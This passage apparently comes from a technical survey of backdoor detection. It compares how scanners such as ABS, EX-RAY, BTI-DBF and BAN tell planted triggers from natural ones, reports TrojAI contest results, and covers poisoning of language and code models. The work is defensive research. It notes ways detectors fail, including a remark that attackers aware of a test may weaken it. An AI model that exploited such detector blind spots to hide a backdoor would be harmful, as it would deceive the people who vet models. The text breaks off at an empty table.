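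Reese and colleagues expected adversarial training to make infected models harder to detect by trigger inversion, and these results suggest that it can also make clean models harder to judge correctly. Tao and colleagues found that mild adversarial training left natural patches in ImageNet models with success rates above 70%. With the strongest version, the patches exceeded the size limit, but accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. If contest models behave similarly, strong adversarial training should not give them more natural patches, and the extra errors may come from how the detectors work.

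Reese and colleagues also attacked the round 11 traffic-sign models directly. They optimised patches of several sizes, on the sign or in the background, each from five random starting points. Large patches in the background worked well on nearly every model, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. A small patch covering 5% to 15% of the sign was the fairest comparison with the planted polygons.

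On infected models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted backdoor. When Reese and colleagues excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, success rates were similar on clean and infected models. They report that natural patches of the same kind as the planted triggers succeeded less than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the contest's measurements.

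That conclusion is safest for round 11, where most teams' detectors misjudged only 1 of 108 clean models. A round with so few errors cannot show whether natural patches caused the errors elsewhere. To find out, Reese and colleagues propose giving each clean model a vulnerability score and checking whether detectors raise more alarms on models with high scores. The score measures how much a model's error rate changes with an irrelevant feature of the input while the true class stays the same. They tried it on a classifier of satellite images, where the error rate for military facilities depended strongly on the time of day. They left the comparison with detectors to future work, so it remains unknown whether false alarms are more common in models with natural vulnerabilities.

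### Harmless triggers in language models

Backdoors are hard even to define for language models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a post on defences against poisoned training data, point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The phrase works like a trigger because it is short and fixed, and it reliably changes the model's behaviour on almost any input. A model that follows instructions responds to a nearly endless number of such phrases, so a scanner that looks for all of them will flag every such model.

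Knowing that a behavior was trained in deliberately is not enough to tell a backdoor from a false alarm, because developers also deliberately train models to follow instructions. The scanner needs some criterion for which behaviors are malicious. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that looks for one security flaw at a time in the code that a model writes. A second language model checks whether the flaw is there. The drawback is that someone has to name the flaw before the scan. In one test, the researchers planted three flaws in the same model, and CodeScan found all three in separate scans, which took between three minutes and five and a half hours.

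Knowing the objective isn't enough to identify which trigger somebody planted, either. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of different words and word fragments to harmful requests and recorded how often infected models complied. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many others, and in one model it ranked near the middle. A definition based on malice excludes the Spanish phrase but still includes these unplanted triggers, so it doesn't resolve the dispute about origin.

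### Natural backdoors in code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for natural backdoors in language models for code. They covered 44 combinations of model, task and target, drawn from five models and four tasks. The trigger was a new name for a variable or function, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. In one example, renaming a variable made a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to detect defects classify faulty code as sound.

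Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent in all these models, but the success rates vary widely. In defect detection, they ranged from 3% to 74%, while planted triggers in the same models worked nearly 100% of the time. In summarising and repairing code, most were below 10%. None of the natural triggers reached the 80% that Tao and colleagues achieved on text classifiers, and many would not count as backdoors by the standards of an image scanner.

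The study also found that planted triggers shifted CodeBERT's last-layer representation of the code by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. Chen and colleagues consider natural triggers more covert for this reason. But natural triggers also changed the model's answer much less often, so one would expect their average shift to be smaller.

To study the causes, they looked for words that occur unusually often in code with the target label. Every trigger they examined contained at least one such word. In the code search task, the trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" moved a piece of code up to the top 31% of results on average for queries containing the word "file". Without "filename" in the trigger, the code reached only the top 41%, while removing other parts usually made little difference. The most strongly associated words had little effect on their own, so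 the combination of words also matters. Changing the training settings one at a time also made little difference.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to biased data, but some of these words are reasonable clues. The trigger that makes a model describe writing as reading contains the word "read" three times. Programmers name functions after what the functions do, so the word is real evidence for the target, like the junco's beak, but the model gives it too much weight.

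ScanNBT searches for many natural triggers in one model. It improves a trigger step by step until the success rate has not risen for ten steps, then saves the best version. It then bans the words in that trigger and starts again from a random trigger. An earlier method, EliBadCode, keeps improving a single trigger and tends to return close variants of it.

On CodeBERT, ScanNBT's triggers for defect detection worked 22.0% of the time on average, compared with 20.9% for EliBadCode's. ScanNBT's triggers were far more varied. For one target, 93% of their words were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode's. Much of that difference comes from ScanNBT's ban on reusing words, but the variety is still useful for repair, because retraining a model to ignore known triggers may leave undiscovered ones working.

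Chen and colleagues tested ScanNBT on clean models and counted the triggers it found as discoveries, so their results don't include a false alarm rate. On an infected model, the same search could return both natural triggers and the planted one, and has no step for telling them apart.

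## Comparing a trigger's features with the natural differences between classes

EX-RAY, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021 and extended in 2022, discards natural triggers by examining what each trigger does inside the network. Its premise is that a natural trigger works through the features that distinguish the victim class from the target class, such as the junco's beak, while a planted trigger works through other features.

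*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a cat as a bird whenever a butterfly is also in the picture. Any butterfly causes the mistake, so the trigger has no fixed size or pattern. But the features that cause it are those of cats and butterflies, and none are those of birds.

A small repair experiment fits the premise that natural triggers use features that distinguish the classes. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five infected CIFAR-10 models on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered triggers, then searched for triggers again. The average size of the planted triggers rose from 19 to 97, while that of the natural triggers rose only from 26 to 60, even though the clean models lost more accuracy. In one clean model, the natural trigger connected the cat and dog classes. A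 model can unlearn a planted patch with little loss of accuracy, but it needs the features that separate cats from dogs to classify them correctly.

### A trigger made from the target class

The premise is weakest when the planted trigger shows the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting pieces of dog photographs as triggers in CIFAR-10 models, with dogs as the target class. They trained ten infected models for each patch size and also scanned 20 clean models.

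| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Success rate in clean models | Infected models detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 8% | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 12% | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 16% | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 70% | 5 of 10 |

The scanner wrongly flagged two of the clean models. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest patch is hardly a meaningful attack, because it makes even untampered models classify most images as dogs. That is fair, but the five models that the scanner missed had still been tampered with. EX-RAY infers a trigger's origin from how it works, and this inference fails if a planted trigger works like a natural one. The inference was surprisingly reliable for the smaller patches, perhaps because the infected models had learned details of the patch that other dog pictures lack.

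The same failure can happen by accident. In one infected TrojAI model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified it as a natural trigger. The opposite error occurred in a clean model with two signs so alike that almost any small disturbance could make the model classify one as the other. The disturbance that ABS found did not resemble the difference between the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger.

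More generally, an attacker who knows the test may be able to weaken it.

### Exchanging features between two images

EX-RAY does not search for triggers. It takes candidates from another scanner, usually ABS, and needs about ten clean images per class.

It splits the network at a hidden layer, by default the second-last convolutional layer. The first part, g, turns an image into a list of feature maps, each recording where in the image a certain feature occurs. The second part, h, turns the feature maps into a prediction. Take an image x_v of victim class V and an image x_t of target class T. The scanner looks for a feature mask M with one value for each feature map. A value of 1 means that the two images exchange this feature map, and 0 means that each keeps its own. (The mask of a candidate trigger is a different thing, as it covers pixels.) The exchange must swap both predictions:

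h(M · g(x_t) + (1 − M) · g(x_v)) = T

h(M · g(x_v) + (1 − M) · g(x_t)) = V

In the first line, the victim image receives features from the target image, and in the second line the reverse happens. The scanner looks for the mask with the smallest sum that meets both conditions. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose faces differ only in the nose. Exchanging both the nose and the mouth would also swap the predictions, but the mouth is unnecessary, so the smallest mask leaves it out.

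Trying every combination of feature maps would take far too long. EX-RAY therefore allows mask values between 0 and 1, where 0.5 mixes two feature maps equally, and uses gradient descent to minimise

sum(M) + w₁ · loss₁ + w₂ · loss₂

The two losses are the cross-entropies for the two conditions. Each weight is large while its loss is above 0.1 and small otherwise. The search starts with a mask full of ones, which exchanges everything and swaps the predictions. It then shrinks the mask, and the large weights push the mask to grow again whenever a prediction is about to return to its original class.

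Ten images from each class form 100 possible pairs. To save time, the scanner shuffles both sets, matches them one to one and fits a single mask to the ten resulting pairs.

EX-RAY runs this procedure twice. The first run produces a mask, M₁, of the features that separate victim images from target images. The second produces a mask, M₂, of the features that separate victim images from the same images with the candidate trigger added.

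### A toy case with five features

Suppose a network describes a road sign by five features, each either 0 or 1. The victim class is a blue octagon with a cross, and the target class is a blue octagon with an arrow. A clean model predicts the victim class if the cross is stronger than the arrow, and the target class otherwise. An infected model does the same, except that it always predicts the target class when a purple patch is present.

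| Image | Octagon | Blue | Cross | Arrow | Purple patch | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Victim |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Target |
| Victim with the cross smudged out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Target |
| Victim with a purple patch, infected model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Target |

To find M₁, the scanner compares the first two rows. If it exchanges only the cross, the victim image has neither symbol and is classified as a target sign, but the target image has both symbols and is still classified as a target sign. Exchanging only the arrow also fails to swap the predictions. Exchanging both symbols swaps them, so M₁ contains the cross and the arrow.

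The smudge is a natural trigger that works on the clean model. The smudged image differs from the victim image only in the cross, so M₂ contains only the cross. For the planted trigger, M₂ contains only the purple patch.

EX-RAY classifies a trigger as natural if the overlap between the two masks is large enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

with β set to 0.8. For the smudge, the overlap is 1 and the smaller mask also has a sum of 1. Since 1 is greater than 0.8, the trigger is natural. For the purple patch the overlap is 0, so the trigger counts as planted. Comparing the overlap with the smaller mask means that a natural trigger doesn't have to involve every difference between the two classes.

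The toy case also shows why the exchange must run both ways. If the scanner only had to turn the victim image into a target sign, exchanging either the cross or the arrow would be enough, and it might select the arrow. The arrow does not overlap with the smudge's mask, so the scanner would report a clean model as infected. This can happen because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. Liu and colleagues found a real example in a clean model from TrojAI round 3, where the two one-way masks had only one feature map in common, while the two-way masks shared many.

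### The cross-check

In practice, the two searches may return different masks even for a natural trigger, because they use few images and can settle in local optima. EX-RAY therefore also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. It uses M₂ to exchange features between victim and target images, and M₁ to exchange features between victim images and their stamped copies. If over 80% of the predictions change as intended in all four directions, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural even though the masks overlap little. The purple patch fails this test as well, because neither the ordinary victim image nor the target image contains the patch.

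EX-RAY classifies a model as clean only if it classifies all the model's candidate triggers as natural, so each extra candidate adds a chance of a false alarm. ABS supplies an average of 8.5 candidates per model. If EX-RAY had an independent 5% chance of misclassifying each natural trigger, it would flag about a third of clean models with eight candidates.

### Results with ABS on the TrojAI models

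Liu and colleagues set ABS to accept fairly large triggers so it would miss few backdoors and give EX-RAY many natural triggers to remove. They tested models with polygon patches separately from models with photo filters, but used the same clean models for both. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ABS alone and the second for ABS with EX-RAY.

| Models | Infected models detected | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
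| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
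| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 71% → 100% |

For the polygons in round 2, EX-RAY cut ABS's false alarm rate from 39% to 3%, but it also discarded 56 correct detections, which raised the number of missed backdoors from 22 to 78. The 0% to 30% increase in missed backdoors that Liu and colleagues describe as small is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY discarded. The number of missed backdoors more than doubled in all six TrojAI tests, and for the polygons in round 4 it rose from 6 to 38.

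The accuracy figures favour a scanner with few false alarms because the tests contain more clean models than infected ones. A scanner that called every model clean would be right 67% of the time in rounds 2 and 3, and 78% of the time for the polygons in round 4. EX-RAY's 86% for the polygons is less impressive than it looks next to ABS's 44%, because it is only 8 percentage points higher than calling every model clean would achieve.

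In the first test, the cross-check reduced EX-RAY's false alarms on clean models from 33 to 19, but also reduced its detections of infected models from 206 to 198. For the filters in round 4, it reduced false alarms from 93 to 46 but led to 33 fewer detections.

EX-RAY's results also depend on the choice of layer. In the first test, it detected 141 infected models and wrongly flagged 6 clean ones when it used the last convolutional layer. With a layer in the middle of the network, it detected 215 infected models but wrongly flagged 54 clean ones. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 89% as β varied from 0.7 to 0.95. These comparisons used the same models as the main results, so the main results are somewhat optimistic if Liu and colleagues used the comparisons to choose the settings.

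EX-RAY also works with other scanners, but it cannot recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed. With *Neural Cleanse* on the round 2 polygons, it reduced false alarms from 332 to 73, but also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127. It helped less with a contest entry from the research institute SRI, which already used a classifier trained on 800 models to judge its triggers. EX-RAY reduced that entry's false alarms from 17 to 9 of 158 clean models and lost one of its 120 detections.

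### Do simpler comparisons work as well?

An alternative is to compare activations directly. A natural trigger should make the network's activations on victim images similar to those on target images, so the distance between them should be small. Liu and colleagues tried this on two TrojAI models and found the opposite, with a distance of 0.59 in the infected model and 0.74 in the clean one. When they counted only the 10% of neurons that contributed most to the prediction, the distances were 0.22 and 0.21. Selecting neurons this way does not solve the problem because a neuron can be important for recognising a class without helping to distinguish it from another. For example, an octagon detector responds equally to both blue signs.

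The next table compares several such filters on the polygon models. DeepLift and occlusion are attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. Liu and colleagues reported the best separation they could find for these two methods and for the plain distance.

| Filter added to ABS | Round 2: detected | Round 2: false alarms | Round 4: detected | Round 4: false alarms |
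| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 254 | 218 | 137 | 355 |
| Activation distance | 188 | 93 | 73 | 137 |
| DeepLift | 152 | 11 | 84 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 173 | 24 | 85 | 52 |
| One-way exchange, victim to target | 157 | 19 | 107 | 82 |
| One-way exchange, target to victim | 134 | 4 | 102 | 56 |
| EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 105 | 53 |

EX-RAY had the highest accuracy in all six TrojAI tests, although its lead over DeepLift on the round 2 filters was only half a percentage point. On the ImageNet models, the plain activation distance also separated all 7 infected models from all 17 clean ones, so EX-RAY's perfect score there is weak evidence that exchanging features helps.

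The results for one-way exchange only partly match the explanation in the toy case. In round 4, turning victim images into target images caused 29 more false alarms than EX-RAY and detected about as many infected models, as expected. In round 2, it caused as many false alarms as EX-RAY but missed 41 more infected models. The two-way exchange evidently helps, but suppressed victim features cannot fully explain why.

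### Large and composite triggers

The 2022 version presents EX-RAY as a detector for triggers that are too large for a size test. One such trigger is the butterfly, a composite attack, which combines ordinary features of several classes. Liu and colleagues tested composite attacks on five datasets, with 20 infected and 20 clean models for each. ABS alone was 58% to 70% accurate, even with the best possible size limit. With EX-RAY and a limit of half the image, it was 83% to 88% accurate.

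Over all five datasets, detections rose from 71 to 92 of 100, while false alarms fell from 45 to 21. EX-RAY can only remove candidates, so the extra detections must come from the looser size limit, which lets ABS keep large triggers it would otherwise reject. The 21% false alarm rate is still high, and much higher than on the TrojAI models.

One infected face-recognition model classified George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush whenever Barbara Bush also appeared in the picture. ABS recovered a noise-like pattern from this model and an equally meaningless one from a clean model, so a person could not have told by looking which pattern came from the infected model. The features of the clean model's pattern were a subset of those that separate father and son, while the features of the infected model's pattern were largely different from those.

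Accuracy rose similarly for the other attacks. For triggers that imitate a reflection in a window, it rose from 55–68% to 80–85%. For hidden-trigger attacks, in which the training images never show the trigger, it rose from 68% to 85%. These tests had equal numbers of infected and clean models, so guessing would have been right half the time. Some of the older scanners did barely better. TABOR, whose score favours small and compact triggers, detected 3 of 20 composite attacks and 2 of 20 reflection attacks on CIFAR-10, without false alarms.

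### Removing benign features before the search

EX-RAY sorts triggers after another scanner has found them. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, a method designed to keep natural features out of the search from the start. It relies on benign features being easier for a customer to identify than backdoor features, because the customer has clean images but no triggered ones.

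BTI-DBF also splits the network into a first part g and a second part h. It looks for a feature mask m that minimises

loss(h(m · g(x)), y) − loss(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y)

over clean images x with correct classes y. The first term is small if the features inside the mask are enough to recognise the image. Subtracting the second term rewards masks that leave nothing useful outside. BTI-DBF treats whatever is outside as possible backdoor features.

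It then trains a second network, G, to alter images by minimising

‖m · (g(x) − g(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) · (g(x) − g(G(x)))‖

with a limit on how much the image may change. G learns to leave the benign features alone and to change the others as much as possible. The class that the model predicts most often for the altered images is the suspected target. This takes one search instead of one per class, and about a minute for a CIFAR-10 model.

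Xu and colleagues trained ten infected CIFAR-10 models for each type of attack and ran the methods five times on each model. The table shows how often the methods identified the right target class.

| Trigger | *Neural Cleanse* | BTI-DBF without the feature mask | BTI-DBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Faint overlaid picture (Blended) | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Pattern on correctly labelled images | 100% | 58% | 100% |
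| Slight warping (WaNet) | 16% | 24% | 100% |
| Pattern that varies with the image (IAD) | 18% | 22% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 16% | 44% | 98% |

The middle column suggests that the feature mask accounts for most of the method's success. However, the method always selects some class as the target, and would do so even for a clean model. Every model in this test was infected, so the results don't show how often the method raises false alarms.

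### A mask that fills with ones

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing in its objective limits the size of the mask, so the mask can fill with ones. All features then count as benign, and the first loss is as small as the model can make it. The second loss is large because the rest of the network receives only zeros. This satisfies the objective without separating benign features from backdoor features. They fix this by adding a penalty on the sum of the mask, much like the size penalty in trigger inversion.

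The table shows how full the mask was with and without the penalty, and how many of 20 infected CIFAR-10 models BTI-DBF detected.

| Attack | Mask without penalty | Mask with penalty | Detected without penalty | Detected with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 98% | 28% | 5 | 18 |
| Blended | 99% | 25% | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 94% | 90% | 7 | 18 |
| IAD | 96% | 96% | 19 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 89% | 87% | 20 | 20 |

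The first two rows fit the criticism well. The others fit it less well. The IAD mask, for example, was 96% full, yet BTI-DBF detected 19 of the 20 models. The mask figures seem to come from a single model per attack, but a nearly full mask is evidently harmless if the backdoor's features are among the few outside it. *BAN* attributes the difference to how prominent the backdoor is at this layer. Simple patches leave weaker traces there than warping or colour changes do, which helps explain why newer scanners can do worse than *Neural Cleanse* on the oldest attack.

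The first two rows are harder to reconcile with the original paper, where BTI-DBF identified the correct target for BadNets and Blended every time. Identifying the target of a model known to be infected is easier than deciding whether a model is infected, and the two groups may also have trained their models differently.

BAN, the scanner the paper is named after, also checks which mistakes a network makes after a small change to its weights, chosen to increase the error on clean images as much as possible. These mistakes are spread over many classes in a clean model but tend to fall into the target class in an infected one. BAN then removes the features inside the mask, which strengthens this effect, and flags the model if the mistakes concentrate in one class.

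On 60 clean CIFAR-10 models with three architectures, BAN raised no false alarms. The corrected BTI-DBF raised 9, and two other scanners that search among internal features, FeatureRE and Unicorn, raised 10 and 20. This is better evidence than most papers report. However, *Neural Cleanse* also raised no false alarms, so these clean models may contain few convincing natural triggers. BAN's average accuracy over clean and infected models was 97%, compared with 86% for the corrected BTI-DBF and 61% for *Neural Cleanse*.

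Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) also found problems with BTI-DBF in *REFINE*, which shares three authors with the BTI-DBF paper. The method recovered a BadNets patch well but returned a very different pattern for a Blended trigger. They add that methods of this kind often find "pseudo-triggers", which come from the network's general weakness to adversarial changes. A defender who trains a repair on such a pattern may damage the benign features and leave the backdoor in place. Excluding benign features from the search evidently does not exclude every natural trigger, since some work through features that clean images hardly use.

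### Penalising the target class's own features

BTI-DBF uses one mask for all classes, but the features that identify a dog differ from those that identify a truck. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) therefore fits a separate mask for each class. Its method, CSO, can be added to existing scanners.

They argue that strong natural features cause both false alarms and missed backdoors. In a clean model, a class that is very easy to recognise can get an extreme score and raise a false alarm. In an infected model, such a class can hide the real target by making the target's score look ordinary.

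A linear model illustrates the remedy. Suppose a scanner scores each class by the largest output that any input of length 1 can produce, which equals the length of the class's weight vector. The target class's weight vector has a natural part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a backdoor part of length 2, so its score is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. An uninfected class with strong natural features has a weight vector of length 5, so it looks more suspicious than the target. If the scanner instead allows only inputs at right angles to all training images of the class it is testing, the uninfected class's score drops to 0, because its weights are a combination of its own training images. The target class keeps its backdoor part and scores 2.

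In a deep network, CSO replaces this strict rule with a penalty. For a trial input z and a suspected target class t, the penalty is the average of

max(0, cos(g(z), v_t · g(x)))

over the clean images x of class t. Here v_t is the feature mask for the class, and the cosine measures how closely the input's features point in the same direction as the class's own. Yang and colleagues add the penalty to the objectives of *Neural Cleanse*, PT-RED and MM-BD, and report that it makes such scanners more sensitive. MM-BD then needs clean images, which it previously did not. *CSO-LLM* (2026) carries the idea over to language models.

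The linear argument will hold less exactly in practice. In common linear classifiers, such as the multiclass perceptron, a class's weights also contain negative contributions from images of other classes, so the scores of uninfected classes would not fall exactly to zero. The scanner also has only a few of the images that define the class. CSO chooses its masks with an objective of the same form as BTI-DBF's, also without a size penalty, so its masks may fill with ones as well. Its penalty on similarity would then apply to everything in the class's images, including background features unrelated to the class.

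## The trade-off between missed backdoors and false alarms across many models

Most changes to a scanner reduce one kind of error and increase the other. EX-RAY, for example, removed most of ABS's false alarms on the TrojAI models, but also some of its correct detections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common backdoors are and how harmful each kind of error is.

### Error rates and the ROC curve

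The true positive rate is the share of infected models that a scanner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most scanners give each model a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so each rate rises or stays the same.

Suppose three infected models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

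| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 33% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0.5 for random guessing. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen infected model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the infected model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the area is 0.89.

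The area depends only on how the scanner ranks the models. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.89, although a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing. The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose the scores of clean and infected models follow normal curves of equal width, and the area is 0.90. The scanner then finds 57% of the infected models at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, but only 30% at one that allows 1%.

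### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA funded several teams to build detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran contests that outsiders could also enter. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 models for the contests, about half of them infected.

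For the early image rounds, the team pasted artificial traffic signs onto street photographs. It infected models using the *BadNets* method, with a coloured polygon or a photo filter as the trigger. It trained each network from a different random starting point, so contestants could not find a backdoor by comparing a model's weights with those of a clean original.

NIST released one set of models, labeled to show which had backdoors, and kept a separate test set secret. Contestants submitted software, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection. A team could submit about twice a day and might gradually fit its detector to the test set, so NIST also kept a holdout set to check for this.

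The contests became harder over time. Round 2 used 22 network designs, and its models had 5 to 25 classes. It produced so many false alarms that the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Round 4 added triggers that work only in a certain position, allowed several backdoors in one model, and cut the number of clean images per class from 10–20 to 2–5. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models. The organisers also released fewer labelled models in these rounds, in some cases only one clean and one infected.

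Detectors often mistook ordinary classification errors for backdoors, so the contest team released only accurate models. It set aside another 28,235 that were either surplus or not accurate enough. Many models that a customer might buy are less accurate than the contest models, so detectors could raise more false alarms on badly trained clean models than they did in the contest.

### Cross-entropy and the target of 0.3465

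In the early rounds, a detector had to give the probability p that each model was infected. NIST scored these probabilities by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss is −log(p) for an infected model and −log(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models.

A detector that always gives a 50% probability of a backdoor has a loss of log(2), or 0.693. The target was half of that, 0.3465. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 71% every time would just reach it. A detector that sometimes errs and states the same confidence in every verdict has to be right 89% of the time to reach the target.

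Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply under this rule. Suppose a detector judges ten models, gives each verdict a probability of 99%, and gets nine right. Each correct verdict adds 0.01 to the total loss and the wrong one adds 4.61, for an average of 0.47. If the detector limits its confidence to 90%, each correct verdict adds 0.11 and the wrong one adds 2.30. The average falls to 0.33, which beats the target even though the verdicts are the same. A probability of 100% for a wrong answer would make the loss infinite.

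Contestants soon learned to limit their probabilities in this way and spent much of their time adjusting them. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme later made the area under the ROC curve its main measure because it measures how well a detector separates infected models from clean ones, regardless of how its confidence scores are scaled. With this change, a good result no longer shows where to set the threshold.

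### The trigger size limit

ABS needs a size limit for the patches it accepts as triggers. When Liu and colleagues raised this limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, correct detections increased, but false alarms also rose to more than 400 of the 552 clean models in round 2.

The main tests on that round used a limit of 900 pixels, at which ABS missed 22 infected models and flagged 218 clean ones. Raising the limit to 3,200 pixels would add at most 22 detections but more than 180 false alarms, or at least eight for each extra detection.

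A low size limit may still catch some larger triggers, because the recovered patch can be much smaller than the planted one, as with Trojan Square.

Adversarial training allowed larger limits without many more false alarms. In round 3, ABS flagged 41% of the clean models with a limit of 1,600 pixels, about the same as in round 2 with 900. But in round 4, it flagged 70% with a limit of 1,200. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of clean images, which makes it easy to find a patch that works on all of them.

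With few clean images, a scanner can accept many patches that work on only part of a class. A patch that works on half of a class's images has a 0.003% chance of working on all of 15 randomly chosen ones, but a 12.5% chance of working on all of three. A model with 20 classes has 380 pairs of victim and target. If each pair had one such patch, an average of 0.01 per model would pass the test with 15 images, compared with about 48 with three. Lowering the limit on patch size only partly makes up for having too few images.

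### Leaderboard results

Liu and colleagues also entered ABS in the contests, both alone and with EX-RAY. These are the results on the secret test models:

| Round | Loss, ABS | Loss, ABS with EX-RAY | ROC area, ABS | ROC area, ABS with EX-RAY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.736 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.549 | 0.902 |

With EX-RAY, the entry beat the target in all three rounds. When Liu and colleagues wrote their paper in 2021, the entry ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. ABS took 337 seconds per model, and EX-RAY added another 95.

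In round 2, ABS alone ranked the models much better than chance, but its loss was barely below 0.693, the loss of a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. This was probably because ABS assigned too high a probability to its false alarms. In round 4, its loss was above 0.693 and its ranking was close to chance.

EX-RAY may not account for all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues describe tuning the combined scanner, including its trigger size limit, on the released models. If they did not tune ABS alone in the same way, part of the difference comes from the tuning.

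Tuning on released models can also mislead a team about its own detector. Reese and colleagues report that three consecutive entries from one team in round 4 did very well on the released models but poorly on the secret ones. The team's next entry did worse on the released models but beat the target on the secret ones. The entries that Reese and colleagues examined did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have distorted the leaderboard.

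The programme's other main approach was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when contestants had labelled models for reference, but it was much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion took far more computing but remained more effective as models grew. Neither approach transferred easily to new kinds of model, and teams had to work hard to adapt an image detector to text. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations also check where a model came from and monitor it in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

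### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half of the models in a contest are infected, but the share is probably much smaller among models that people download or buy. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, 100 of them infected, using a scanner with the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on the round 2 polygons.

ABS alone finds 92 of the infected models (92%) and flags about 3,910 clean ones (39.5%), so only 2% of its alarms are correct. With EX-RAY added, it finds 72 infected models (72%) and flags about 341 clean ones (3.4%), which raises the share of correct alarms to 17%. The table shows how this share depends on the number of infected models.

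| Infected models | Correct alarms, ABS | Correct alarms, ABS with EX-RAY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 21% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

A model that passes the scan is less likely to be infected. If 1% of all models are infected, the share falls to 0.13% among those that pass ABS alone and 0.29% among those that pass ABS with the filter.

For these 10,000 models, the filter prevents about 3,570 false alarms and misses 20 more backdoors, or about 176 false alarms prevented for each extra miss. The filter is worth using if a missed backdoor does less than 176 times as much harm as a false alarm. For example, if rejecting a clean model and finding another costs $5,000, the filter is worth using if a missed backdoor costs less than about $880,000.

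The filter is less useful when infected models are more common. It prevents 16 false alarms per extra missed backdoor when 10% of models are infected, but only 1.8 when half are. A company that scans models from a supplier it already distrusts should probably leave the filter off. The same is true if it has an easy and reliable way to check each alarm, because it can then handle the extra false alarms from a sensitive first scan.

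These figures all depend on the infected models resembling those in the contest. A new kind of trigger could greatly lower the true positive rate without reducing false alarms.

### How many clean models a claim needs

Even a modest false alarm rate can ruin a scanner's usefulness when backdoors are rare, so it matters how precisely a test measures that rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms on n independent clean models is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

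r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six models, this gives 39%.

| Clean models without a false alarm | Highest compatible rate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
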